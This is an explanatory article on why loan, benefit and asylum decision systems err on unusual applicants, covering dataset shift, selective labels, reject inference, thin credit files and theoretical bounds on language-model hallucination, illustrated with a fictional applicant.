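# Unusual applicants in automated decisions: why AI systems err on them and how such cases can be detected beforehand

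## What makes an application unusual for an AI system

Banks, insurers, benefit offices, immigration authorities and employers use software to help decide who gets a loan, a policy, a payment, protection or a job. Most applicants look much like thousands who applied before them, but some are edge cases, meaning that the system learned from few or no cases like theirs. AI systems tend to make more mistakes on edge cases, and applicants usually have no way of knowing that they are one.

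Halina, a fictional loan applicant, is 58 and has only two years of financial records in the country. She has income from both a job and self-employment, and she lives with an adult child who is studying. An experienced loan officer has probably seen each of these circumstances many times. Whether Halina is unusual for an AI system depends on the kind of system and the data it was trained on.

### Three kinds of system

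A *rule engine* applies rules that people wrote and programmers turned into code. It does not learn from data, and it gives the same result every time for the same facts. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the examples of agencies that code their existing eligibility policy for benefits and employers whose software rejects anyone without a minimum qualification.

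A *scoring model* turns recorded attributes into a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Its developers supply past cases with known results, and a training procedure finds the pattern that links the attributes to the results. The result may be something that happened, such as whether the borrower repaid, or what an official decided at the time. If it is an official's decision, the model learns to imitate officials, including their mistakes.

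A *language model* is trained on text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe. Its training text may therefore not include any past applications and their outcomes. In use, it receives the case file, perhaps with the rules, and writes a summary or an answer.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude software that only executes human-written rules from the EU AI Act's definition of AI, though they include some systems that draw inferences from encoded expert knowledge. A rule engine that turns Halina down may therefore not count as AI in EU law. Rule engines and language models also mix in practice. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments in which language models convert US benefits policy into program code.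 The conversion went better when the policy logic was simple. This is worrying because a language model could misread a complicated policy and introduce an error into a rule engine, which would then affect every applicant to whom the faulty rule is applied.

### The training distribution

For the two kinds of system that learn, an applicant is unusual relative to the *training distribution*, which describes the cases the model learned from and how often each occurred. An applicant's profile, x, is the full list of their recorded attributes, and p(x) is the density of that profile in the training distribution. If every field is a yes or a no, p(x) is the share of past cases with exactly that profile. For quantities like income, where hardly any two people match exactly, p(x) is the share of past cases in a small region around the profile, divided by the size of the region. When p(x) is low,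 the model had few similar people to learn from.

Past cases are a skewed sample of the people who apply. A lender only finds out whether someone repays if it lent them money, so the applicants it rejected are missing from the data for its next model (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*). In the public sector, data on hard-to-reach groups can cost more to collect, which leaves those groups under-represented (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, *Bridging the gap*). A language model learns from texts, and how often people write about a situation may have little to do with how often it appears in applications.

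A profile can have a low density because of one rare value, such as an age of 97 or an income of two million. It can also combine values that are common on their own but rarely occur together, as Halina's does. Some cases are new because a government has opened a visa route or changed a rule.

The US food benefit SNAP provides a real example of a new kind of case. Certain adults who do not meet a work requirement can get SNAP for only three months in a three-year period. Officials had historically treated the people subject to this time limit as a subset of those subject to SNAP's general work requirements. Then a 2025 law raised the upper age for the time limit from 54 to 64 but did not change the general requirements. As the Food and Nutrition Administration's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2026) explains, people aged 60 to 64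 can now be subject to the time limit but exempt from the general requirements. A developer cannot learn how to handle that combination from case records that predate the law, however many they collect.

An applicant can also be unusual in ways that p(x) does not capture because they lie outside the recorded fields. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of an insurer that prices a policy by the model and colour of the car. An exceptionally skilled driver with a bright red sports car looks typical in the insurer's records and pays the same price as the average driver of such a car.

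### How quickly combinations become rare

Suppose that each of Halina's four circumstances (her age bracket, the short financial record, the mixed income, the adult student at home) applies to 5% of past applicants, independently of the others. In 100,000 records, about 5,000 people share a given one of these circumstances, 250 share a given two, and 12 or 13 share a given three. The expected number who share all four is 100,000 × 0.05⁴, or about 0.6. A lender with 100,000 past customers therefore has a slightly better than even chance of having had none like Halina.

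If 90% of people are typical on each of ten independent attributes, only 35% (0.9 to the tenth power) are typical on all ten. The other 65% are unusual in at least one respect, so a policy of sending every applicant with anything unusual to a human would send most of them. Real files have more attributes than that. *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a version of HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, with 38 attributes and only 2,220 training records. If 38 attributes were independent and 90% of people were typical on each, under 2% would be typical on all of them.

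This calculation is weak because it treats attributes as independent, when some tend to occur together and others rarely do. A 58-year-old is more likely than a 25-year-old to have an adult child who is a student, so being 58 and having such a child is a more common combination than multiplication suggests. Short financial records belong mostly to young people, so Halina's combination of age and short record is rarer.

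Correlation between body measurements makes it more common to be near average on several at once, but possibly nobody is near average on all of them. In *The "Average Man"?*, the US Air Force researcher Daniels (1952) counted how many of 4,063 airmen were near average, meaning roughly in the middle 25 to 30%, on ten measurements useful for clothing. On height alone, 1,055 qualified. Of those, 302 also had a near-average chest, and 143 of the 302 had a near-average sleeve length. After five measurements 28 men were left, and after ten there were none. If the measurements had been unrelated, the count for each one implies that only about 6 men would have been left after five.

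Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues repeated the exercise with a slightly wider band in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (2022). They found 3 people near average on everything among 6,068 US military personnel, and none among 2,391 civilians. Daniels's band is far narrower than the 90% in the example above, so these counts can't be used to estimate the share of unusual loan applications. They do show that the effect also occurs in real data, where measurements are correlated.

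### Rare cases and out-of-distribution cases

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) case comes from a different source or kind than the training cases, whereas a rare case may come from the same source and just be uncommon there. Definitions differ slightly across the five neighbouring research fields that *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) sorts out. A survey of one of those fields, *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), gives the example of a system that has learned what horses look like. For that system, a Falabella (a very small breed) is an outlier because it is improbable but still a horse, while a zebra comes from another distribution.

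The difference matters because more data solves only one of the two problems. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, work with the *support* of a distribution, which is roughly the set of profiles around which it places any probability. Write p(x) for the probability of a profile and p(y|x) for the probability of outcome y given that profile. Inside the support, p(y|x) is well defined even where p(x) is tiny, and a lender could eventually collect data on enough applicants like Halina to estimate it. Chen and Xia show that p(y|x) is arbitrary outside the support, because the training distribution is equally compatible with any value. A scoring model still produces a score there, but the score depends on how the model happens to extrapolate.

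Nobody can observe the support directly. If 100,000 records include no one like Halina, she may be a one-in-160,000 case or belong to a group that the lender has never served, and it is impossible to tell which from the records alone. Developers use OOD scores to try to measure how far a new profile lies from the training data, but these scores have the same ambiguity.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) case can also look ordinary. If a lender starts accepting customers from a new broker who coaches them on how to fill in the form, each profile may be as common as any in the training data, even though the people behind these profiles differ from those the model was trained on.

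### When the whole population of cases moves

Often the whole stream of applications, not just a single applicant, comes to differ from the training data. Statisticians call this *dataset shift*. Its three standard types differ in which probability changes.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of applicants, p(x), changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given applicant, p(y|x), stays the same. This happens, for example, when a bank that has mostly served salaried customers starts advertising to the self-employed. Halina's chance of repaying has not changed, but people like her now make up a larger share of the bank's applications than of the model's training data. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of a model trained in one region and used in another, where people differ in age, income or education.

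Real examples are easy to mislabel. Rising wages change p(y|x) as well as the distribution of incomes if a given salary now indicates a weaker borrower than it used to. Qian and colleagues give rising wages as an example of covariate shift, because an old model that rates people by income may slowly fail.

In *label shift*, also called prior probability shift, the overall frequency of the outcomes, p(y), changes, while the people with each outcome look the same as before, so p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose 5% of all insurance claims are fraudulent, and an insurer's model gives Halina's claim a 20% chance of being fraudulent. If the share of fraudulent claims doubles to 10%, and both fraudulent and honest claims look as they did before, the correct figure for her claim rises to about 35%, even though nothing about her has changed. Qian and colleagues restrict label shift to problems where the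 outcome produces the recorded attributes, as a disease produces symptoms, and they don't include credit scoring among these. *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* uses the term more loosely, describing its HELOC credit data as label shift because the balance of outcomes differs between the ordinary and the OOD portion. Yang and colleagues instead use "label shift" to mean the arrival of outcomes that did not exist in training.

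*Concept shift* is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the same facts now call for a different answer. Until 4 July 2025, a 58-year-old like Halina was too old for the SNAP time limit. A new law then extended the limit up to age 64 for people who met no other exception, according to the Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025). The law also narrowed the exception for adults responsible for a child in the household, from children under 18 to children under 14. A model trained on decisions from 2024 would, with high confidence, wrongly treat a 58-year-old as exempt because of age.

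A moved threshold like this one is a standard example of concept shift, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists as a change that can leave p(x) unchanged. It is hard to detect because the incoming applications can look the same as last year's. According to the paper, any remedy has to include further learning after the shift, for instance from new labelled examples.

### Three different errors

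People tend to say that "the AI got it wrong" about quite different failures.

The characteristic error of a scoring model is a *wrong prediction*. Suppose the model gives Halina a 12% probability of default, when people with her profile default 4% of the time. Her own repayment record cannot reveal the mistake, because repaying is consistent with both figures. Detecting it requires the records of a group of similar people, and for a rare profile there may be no such group. A scoring model cannot produce a made-up fact about her, because it outputs only a number.

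Only language models produce invented facts, or *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements. A summary of Halina's file might mention five years of accounts when the file contains two. The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a 2024 pilot in which a language model summarised interview transcripts for asylum decisions, some of them 50 pages or longer. Specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.

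That 9% counts omissions as well as false statements, so it is not a hallucination rate. The pilot was also too small to test fully whether outcomes differed between kinds of applicant, the most important question here. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the tool went into operation on 27 April 2026, and officials must still read all the evidence and decide the claim themselves. Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the tool uses GPT-4o. That model dates from 2024, so the pilot's figure is a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

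The remaining error is a *rule wrongly applied to correct facts*. A language model may correctly record that Halina is 58 and lives with her adult child, but then exempt her from the SNAP time limit because she has a child at home. The risk grows when one exception overrides another. A rule engine makes this error when its code doesn't match the policy. If a programmer forgets to raise the upper age limit from 54 to 64, the software will wrongly exempt every applicant between those ages from the time limit.

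Rule engines can also fail when the code works exactly as intended. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an assessment for a state-provided caregiver that included a field for foot problems. The assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. The entry was literally true, but the form had no place to record the amputation.

These categories are slightly less distinct for scoring models trained on officials' past decisions. When such a model mispredicts what an official would have decided, the applicant experiences the error as a misapplied rule, even though the software contains no explicit rule. Of the three kinds of system, only language models can make all three errors, and a single fluent answer can contain a made-up fact, a misread exception and a bad estimate of risk.

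## Why scoring models err where they have few examples

A scoring model can give Halina a wrong probability of default because it learned from very few people like her, so chance had a large influence on the estimate. If it learned from nobody like her, it has to extrapolate, and different types of model do this differently. These gaps are hard to fill because lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they rejected. Halina's two-year financial record causes a separate problem, which would remain even if the lender had thousands of customers with equally short records.

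### Estimates from a handful of people

Suppose 10% of people with a given profile default in the long run. If a lender estimates this rate from the share of defaults among n such people, chance will typically put the estimate off by about √(0.10 × 0.90 / n), the *standard error*. This is 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 people but 9.5 points for ten, nearly as large as the rate itself. There is also a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none of the ten default, in which case the lender would estimate a rate of zero.

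The n in this formula is the *local sample size*, the number of past cases that resemble the applicant. If a bank has a million customers but only ten like Halina, the standard error of its estimate for her is still 9.5 points. Collecting more data reduces this error slowly, because halving it takes four times as many similar people.

Real scoring models supplement the ten similar people with less similar ones. A decision tree whose developer requires at least 200 people in each group might put the ten people like Halina together with 190 younger people who also have short records. If the younger people default 18% of the time, Halina gets a score of nearly 18%, with a standard error below 3 points. This estimate is much steadier than one based on the ten alone, but it mostly reflects the younger people's defaults. Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off. When there are few similar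 cases, an estimate based only on them is unstable, and adding enough other people to steady it can bias it heavily.

### Scores outside the data

For applicants outside the range of the training data, the score depends on the type of model. Logistic regression, the traditional method for credit scorecards, computes the log-odds of default as a weighted sum of the applicant's attributes. Suppose a lender's past customers earned between 20,000 and 100,000 a year, and the fitted log-odds, with everything else held fixed, are −1 − 0.02 × income in thousands. The probability of default is then 12% at an income of 50,000 and 4.7% at 100,000. The lender has never had a customer who earned 300,000, but the formula gives such an applicant a 0.09% probability of default, because the log-odds keep falling at the same rate as income rises.

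A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each of which sorts applicants into groups with questions such as "is income above 90,000?" The top group has no upper limit, so someone who earns 300,000 gets the same score as someone who earns 95,000. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that tree ensembles cannot extrapolate past the values found among approved applicants. The shared score can still be extreme. If the top group has a default rate of 1%, the prediction is 1% for everyone in it, however high their income. In the same paper, the tree ensemble XGBoost produced extreme probabilities more often than a logistic regression did.

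Many neural networks use *ReLU* units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible profiles into a finite number of regions and applies a different linear formula in each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this structure makes the network nearly certain of one outcome far from the data. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. In that region, the outputs for "repays" and "defaults" grow linearly at different rates, so the difference between them grows without limit and the probability of one outcome approaches 1.

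The proof covers almost every direction and needs only a mild condition, which an ordinary trained network should meet. Logistic regression is the simplest case, with a single region. Confidence therefore rises with distance from the data, which is the opposite of what a lender would want. Hein and colleagues note that neither rescaling the network's confidence nor rejecting low-confidence predictions exposes these cases. The problem is specific to certain designs, since they also proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to the training examples, approach equal probabilities for all outcomes far from the data.

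The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it matters less for credit, where developers often cap extreme values. For example, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) capped extreme test values at limits taken from the training data in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*. With such a cap, the model treats a person who earns 300,000 like one of the best-paid past customers.

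Capping does not help in Halina's case, because each of her values is ordinary and only the combination is rare. That combination falls in a gap inside the range of the data. A basic logistic regression scores her by adding the effect of a short record, estimated mostly from young people, to the effect of being 58, estimated mostly from people with long records. The sum is right if a short record means the same at 58 as it does at 25, but the lender has hardly any data to check this.

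### When the mix of applicants changes

A model's overall error rate on a population is the average of its error rates on each applicant profile, weighted by how common that profile is. In symbols, this is Σ q(x) err(x), where q(x) is the share of the population with profile x and err(x) is the model's error rate on those applicants.

Suppose a model errs on 5% of applicants with common profiles and 30% of those with rare ones. If rare profiles make up 2% of the training distribution, the overall error rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 30%, or 5.5%. If the lender then opens a branch in a district where 20% of applicants have rare profiles, the error rate at that branch is 10%. The model is as accurate for each group as before, but the overall rate is higher because rare profiles now make up 20% of the average instead of 2%.

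A lender that knows the new mix can correct for it with *importance weighting*. Each past case with profile x counts q(x)/p(x) times, where p is the training distribution and q is the distribution in the new population. Since p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = q(x), the weighted average over the old cases equals the ordinary average over the new population, as long as people with the same profile still behave the same way. In the example, each rare case counts ten times (0.20/0.02) and each common case about 0.82 times. Developers use these weights to train and test models.

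Giving rare cases more weight makes the result depend heavily on a few people. Statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case. If 20 of 1,000 past cases are rare and together carry a fifth of the total weight, the effective sample size is about 377, meaning the weighted data contains roughly as much information as 377 equally weighted cases.

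Real weights can be far more uneven. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and approved 4,000. The bank approved 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. To make the approved applicants represent everyone who applied, each must be weighted by the inverse of their chance of approval. The largest weight was 307, and the effective sample size was 342. Leaving out new customers raised it to about 1,950, but they are the people the bank most needs to learn about.

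Weighting fails where p(x) is zero, because there are no past cases to weight. Bücker also examined the US platform Lending Club, which publishes its declined applications. The lowest credit score among the loans it funded from its 2014 applications was 662, and 66% of the declined applicants scored lower. Weighting the repayment records of borrowers who scored 662 or higher cannot show how people with lower scores would have repaid.

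### Rejected applicants leave no repayment record

The Lending Club data illustrates the *selective labels* problem, in which past decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed. A lender sees the default when it wrongly approves someone, but it doesn't find out when it rejects someone who would have repaid. A model that underrates older people with short records can therefore keep doing so for years, because the people whose repayments would reveal the error never get a loan.

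Retraining can hide the problem. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, used three real loan datasets to simulate a lender. The lender trained a model on a random sample of borrowers, then repeatedly drew new applicants, added only those the model approved to the training data, and retrained the model. Precision and recall, two standard measures of performance, improved over time, while overall accuracy fell slightly and the data became less and less representative. A manager who watched only precision and recall would think the system was getting better.

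A lender can find out directly whether rejected applicants would have repaid by approving some people at random. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, did this with 1,967 applications, and Kozodoi and colleagues analysed the results. Of the people approved at random, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those approved in the normal way.

Kozodoi and colleagues also used the random sample to show that testing a model only on approved customers is misleading. They measured performance by the AUROC, which for a credit score is the chance that a random defaulter gets a riskier score than a random person who repays. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Estimates based on approved customers were typically off by 0.12, an error that could cause a lender to confuse a mediocre model with a good one. When the researchers included rejected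 applicants, repeatedly drawing their unknown outcomes at random from assumed default probabilities, the typical error fell to 0.01.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

Most lenders don't approve people at random, to avoid the losses. Many instead use *reject inference*, which fills in the outcomes that rejected applicants would have had. The crudest method labels them all as defaulters. Another labels them by applying a cutoff to the current model's scores. A third, called parceling, assigns default rates by score range and lets an analyst assume that rejected applicants are riskier than approved ones with similar scores.

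The accuracy of these guesses depends on why the lender rejected people. If its decisions depended only on recorded attributes, approved and rejected people with the same profile should default at the same rate. Statisticians then call the outcomes *missing at random*. But loan officers may have rejected some people because of court judgments that are not in the data. Those people may be riskier than approved people with the same recorded attributes, and the outcomes are then *missing not at random*.

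The lender's own records cannot show whether rejected applicants would have defaulted more often than approved applicants with the same profile. Suppose 100 approved and 100 rejected applicants share a profile, and ten of the approved ones defaulted. The records would be the same whether the rejected applicants would have defaulted at a rate of 10% or 30%.

One proposed remedy relies on a *shadow variable*, an attribute that predicts repayment but has no influence on approval once the other attributes and the eventual outcome are taken into account. Bücker argues that lenders will rarely have one, because a scorecard designed to predict default uses whatever predicts default, so any attribute that helps to predict repayment also influences approval. An attribute that the scorecard ignores could still qualify, but Bücker found no usable candidate in the two lending datasets.

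Bücker co-wrote an earlier analysis of the German bank that used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable. This number had practically no effect on approval, as required, but it also had practically no connection with repayment. On reanalysis, the data was compatible with good risks having anywhere from roughly 1.6 to 630,000 times the odds of approval of bad risks. The bank's decisions could therefore have contained a little information beyond the recorded attributes or an enormous amount.

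Kozodoi and colleagues had the random sample, so they could test reject inference on people the lender would normally have turned away. A model trained only on approved customers had an AUROC of 0.798. Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter reduced it to 0.668. Importance weighting and parceling each reached 0.804, and the researchers' own method reached 0.817. The researchers describe the potential of reject inference as modest, which seems fair.

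The gain is probably even smaller for unusual applicants. The researchers' method first discards the rejected applicants who differ most from the approved ones, because a model's guesses about them would be too unreliable. This is sensible, but it means the improvement comes from moderately unusual people, and the method adds no information about the most unusual ones.

### Thin files

A *thin file*, such as one credit card and two years of history, contains little information about the applicant. This is a separate problem from the lack of similar people discussed so far. Many people have thin files, so such a profile need not be unusual.

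Suppose 1,000 people have identical thin files, but half have a 2% risk of default and half have an 18% risk. The best possible model gives all 1,000 a score of 10%. That score is correct on average, so the model is not biased against the group. But if the lender approves only people with scores below 8%, it rejects all 1,000, including the 500 whose risk is only 2%.

A biased model would be easier to repair. If it gave applicants with thin files a 15% risk of default when only 10% of them default, the lender could compare scores with repayments and lower the scores. No such correction can separate the applicants with a 2% risk from those with an 18% risk, and neither can a more sophisticated model, because their files are identical. Data on a million more customers with thin files would only make the lender more certain of the 10% average. To tell these applicants apart, the lender needs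 to know more about each of them.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, investigated this in the US mortgage market. They linked the credit records of 50 million anonymised consumers from 2009 to 2017 with property, lender and marketing data. To get around selective labels, they looked at whether mortgage applicants later fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. They could see this for nearly all the rejected applicants too. They then checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had predicted those defaults.

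The AUROC was 7% lower for applicants from ethnic and racial minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for the rest. A separate economic model, which used changes in how readily banks approved mortgages around the time of regulatory examinations, gave differences of 5% and 10%. Blattner and Nelson inferred minority status from names and addresses and used a credit bureau's estimates of income, so some applicants were placed in the wrong group.

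They then tested whether the scoring model or the data caused the gaps. They trained their own logistic regressions, random forests and XGBoost models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 variables. The gaps barely changed when they trained a separate model for each group or reweighted the data so that the groups counted equally. If the original score had erred by following patterns that hold for the majority, these changes should have helped.

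The content of people's credit files made a much larger difference. The AUROC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Outcomes were also harder to predict for people with a serious past default. In the paper's own back-of-the-envelope calculation, differences in the kinds of files people had accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

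The rest of the gap occurred mainly among people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict for some groups. They also added payday loan records, which ordinary credit files omit, but this did not narrow the gap. Collecting more data is therefore useful only if it adds new information about the person's ability to repay.

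In their economic model, making scores equally precise for all groups would reduce the differences in approval rates by about half. In Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), Blattner suggests that banks could gather some of the missing information by lending to some people with relatively low scores and seeing who repays, as some financial technology companies already do.

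### Unusual cases that are easy

A scoring model can misjudge an unusual applicant's risk and still reach the right decision. Suppose an applicant earns two million a year, has no debts and wants to borrow 5,000. If their true risk of default is 1% and the lender approves anyone below 15%, the estimate can be ten points too high without changing the decision. An applicant with a common profile and a true risk of 14% is harder to decide correctly, because a small overestimate would lead to a rejection. A measure of how unusual applicants are will therefore flag some who are easy to decide correctly and miss some who are close to the threshold.

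There is also evidence that models that do well on ordinary cases tend to do well on unfamiliar groups. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compared 19 types of model on 15 prediction tasks in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. For each task, they trained the models on some groups of people and tested them on a group held out of training, such as people from another region. Accuracy on the held-out group correlated strongly with accuracy on ordinary cases (0.81). No model consistently beat standard tree ensembles. Methods designed to handle differences between the training and held-out groups narrowed the gap in accuracy, but mostly by doing worse on ordinary cases.

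A high correlation does not mean that the losses are small. These are the changes in accuracy for a well-tuned tree ensemble on four of the tasks, as Gardner and colleagues report them:

| Prediction task | How the held-out group differs | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment of a home-equity credit line (HELOC) | Outside estimate of risk | −22.6 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability status | −14.5 |
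| Receipt of food stamps | Region | −2.4 |
| Unemployment | Education level | −1.3 |

The researchers selected tasks on which standard models showed a clear change in accuracy, so the table doesn't show how large the loss typically is. The size of the loss was closely related to how much the frequency of the outcome differed between groups. Each figure is also an average over a large group, most of whose members may be ordinary, so TableShift gives little indication of the error for a person with Halina's combination of circumstances.

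### Tabular foundation models

The newest scoring models may need fewer local examples. A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network that developers train in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. A lender then supplies its own past cases as context, and the network predicts new cases without further training. Its predictions therefore draw on patterns in other tables as well as on the lender's other customers.

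Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 credit datasets. TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, had the highest average AUROC, at 0.764, against 0.750 for the best tree ensemble, CatBoost. In a test on subsets of nine datasets, its lead over CatBoost shrank from 0.023 with 750 cases to 0.009 with 30,000. But it underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, so the study doesn't measure how well the methods perform on unfamiliar kinds of applicant.

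Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks, including HELOC (*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). They report AUROC losses between 0.003 and 0.060 and conclude that every model got worse on the held-out groups, but elsewhere in the paper they mention that some models improved slightly. The ordinary HELOC test set has only 278 people, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.03, so small differences on HELOC mean very little.

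These losses are smaller than the 22.6 points in the table, but they are measured in AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks people. Accuracy, the measure in the table, also depends on the cutoff, which may be badly wrong when defaults become more common. A lender can then approve far too many applicants even though the model still ranks them fairly well.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) covers two tabular foundation models on 14 datasets, including one on credit default, and rates their losses of accuracy under shift from catastrophic to benign. An average can also hide poor results for a particular group. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), TabPFN has a mean score of 79.6 across three test populations, but its average "worst" score, which in this kind of research normally refers to the worst-served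 group, is 66.8. One version of the paper's adaptation method raises the average worst score to 71.1 with almost no change in the mean, but in one of the three populations it lowers the worst score from 77.0 to 70.9.

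## Why language models guess about rare or incomplete cases

A scoring model returns a number for every applicant, however unusual. A language model can answer that it doesn't know or that the file is incomplete, but it often produces a plausible guess instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on text leads to false statements about facts that the text rarely mentions, and argues that the standard tests of language models reward guessing.

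### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a benefit office asks a language model for the income limit of a hardship grant in a particular town, without giving it any documents. Each town sets its own limit, so nobody can work it out from the limits elsewhere. If the model's training text did not mention the town, the model can only guess.

Say the text contains ten statements of such limits: four about town A, three about town B, and one each about towns C, D and E. The *singleton rate* is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Here, three of the towns appear only once among the ten statements, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%.

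The singleton rate is also an estimate of how much is missing from the data. This is the Good-Turing estimator, which originated with Alan Turing and was published by I. J. Good in 1953. If we remove each of the ten statements in turn, the other nine mention the same town except when the removed statement is about C, D or E. Three of the ten statements would therefore have been new to someone who had read the rest, so an eleventh statement has roughly a 30% chance of being about a town not yet mentioned.

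The model may reproduce the limits for C, D and E perfectly. Towns that appear only once matter because a text with many of them probably omits many other towns.

### From unseen facts to false answers

Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to put a lower limit on the errors of a *base model*. This is a language model after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which it learns to reproduce the patterns in a large body of text. Their theorem on arbitrary facts states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

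err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are false, sr is the singleton rate, and N is the number of training examples. Each question has at least m possible wrong answers, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the answers to other questions. It also assumes that every training example gives either that answer or "I don't know", that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask the same questions as the training text, with the same frequencies. Real text breaks most of these assumptions, but Kalai and colleagues expect that to cause more errors.

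The paper's example is birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers each. If the singleton rate is 20% and there are a billion training examples, the formula's second term subtracts 0.55 percentage points and the third subtracts 0.5, so a perfectly calibrated base model gives a false answer at least 18.9% of the time. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the minimum falls to about 7.7%. For the ten statements about towns, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no useful minimum.

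The proof relies on the training data containing no information about the answers to unseen questions. We can therefore treat those answers as if they were drawn after training, so a guess at a birthday is right one time in 365.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it has not seen the fact, but pretraining does not teach it to do this. If the people in the text answer 90% of questions about grants and say they don't know the other 10%, a model that fits the text well will also tend to answer 90%, including questions about towns it has never come across. The model's calibration error, δ, is roughly the gap between the probability it gives to the responses it considers likely and how often those responses occur in the training distribution. If the gap were large, the model could fit the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down, so pretraining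 tends to make it small.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly higher than the singleton rate, so the limit could not be much higher. The model memorises every answer in its training data and guesses at random on other questions, so all its errors fall on questions it has not seen. It is always right about town A and nearly always wrong when it answers a question about a town it has never seen.

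### Later versions of the bound

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the theorem that did not include questions or the option to abstain. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested it in controlled simulations and found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This halved hallucination in some cases but made the model less well calibrated, a trade-off the theorem allows.

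Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model can't avoid hallucination by giving up calibration if it still produces statements that are absent from its training data. Suppose at most K statements are true and there are U possible statements that the training data does not contain. If all the unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each has a chance of at most K/U. With 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, a model that produces unseen statements hallucinates with a probability of at least 99.9%, and on average at least 99.9% of those statements are false.

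This argument depends on neither calibration nor the amount of training data. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakens as the data grows, which left open the possibility that enough text would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's result rules this out within the same framework. Their experiments add little, because they used very simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality (2026)* instead derives hallucination from limited memory, without assuming calibration.

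Das and Srivastava's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for fields where some new statements are more plausible than others. They trained two language models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. As this share rose, the models more often proposed the correct formula for a material they had not seen, but in a further test of one model, hallucinations also increased. A model that goes beyond its training data in a field with patterns to learn can therefore produce both correct new answers and false ones.

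### Recalled details and deduced results

Whether Halina qualifies for a benefit follows from the rules and her circumstances, so it is not an arbitrary fact. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' examples of the difference, a reader has to memorise that *The Shining* came out in 1977, because no rule determines the year, but anyone who understands decimals can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, even if they have never seen the two numbers side by side. Similarly, a language model that has never come across anyone like Halina can still get her result right if it has the rules and applies them correctly.

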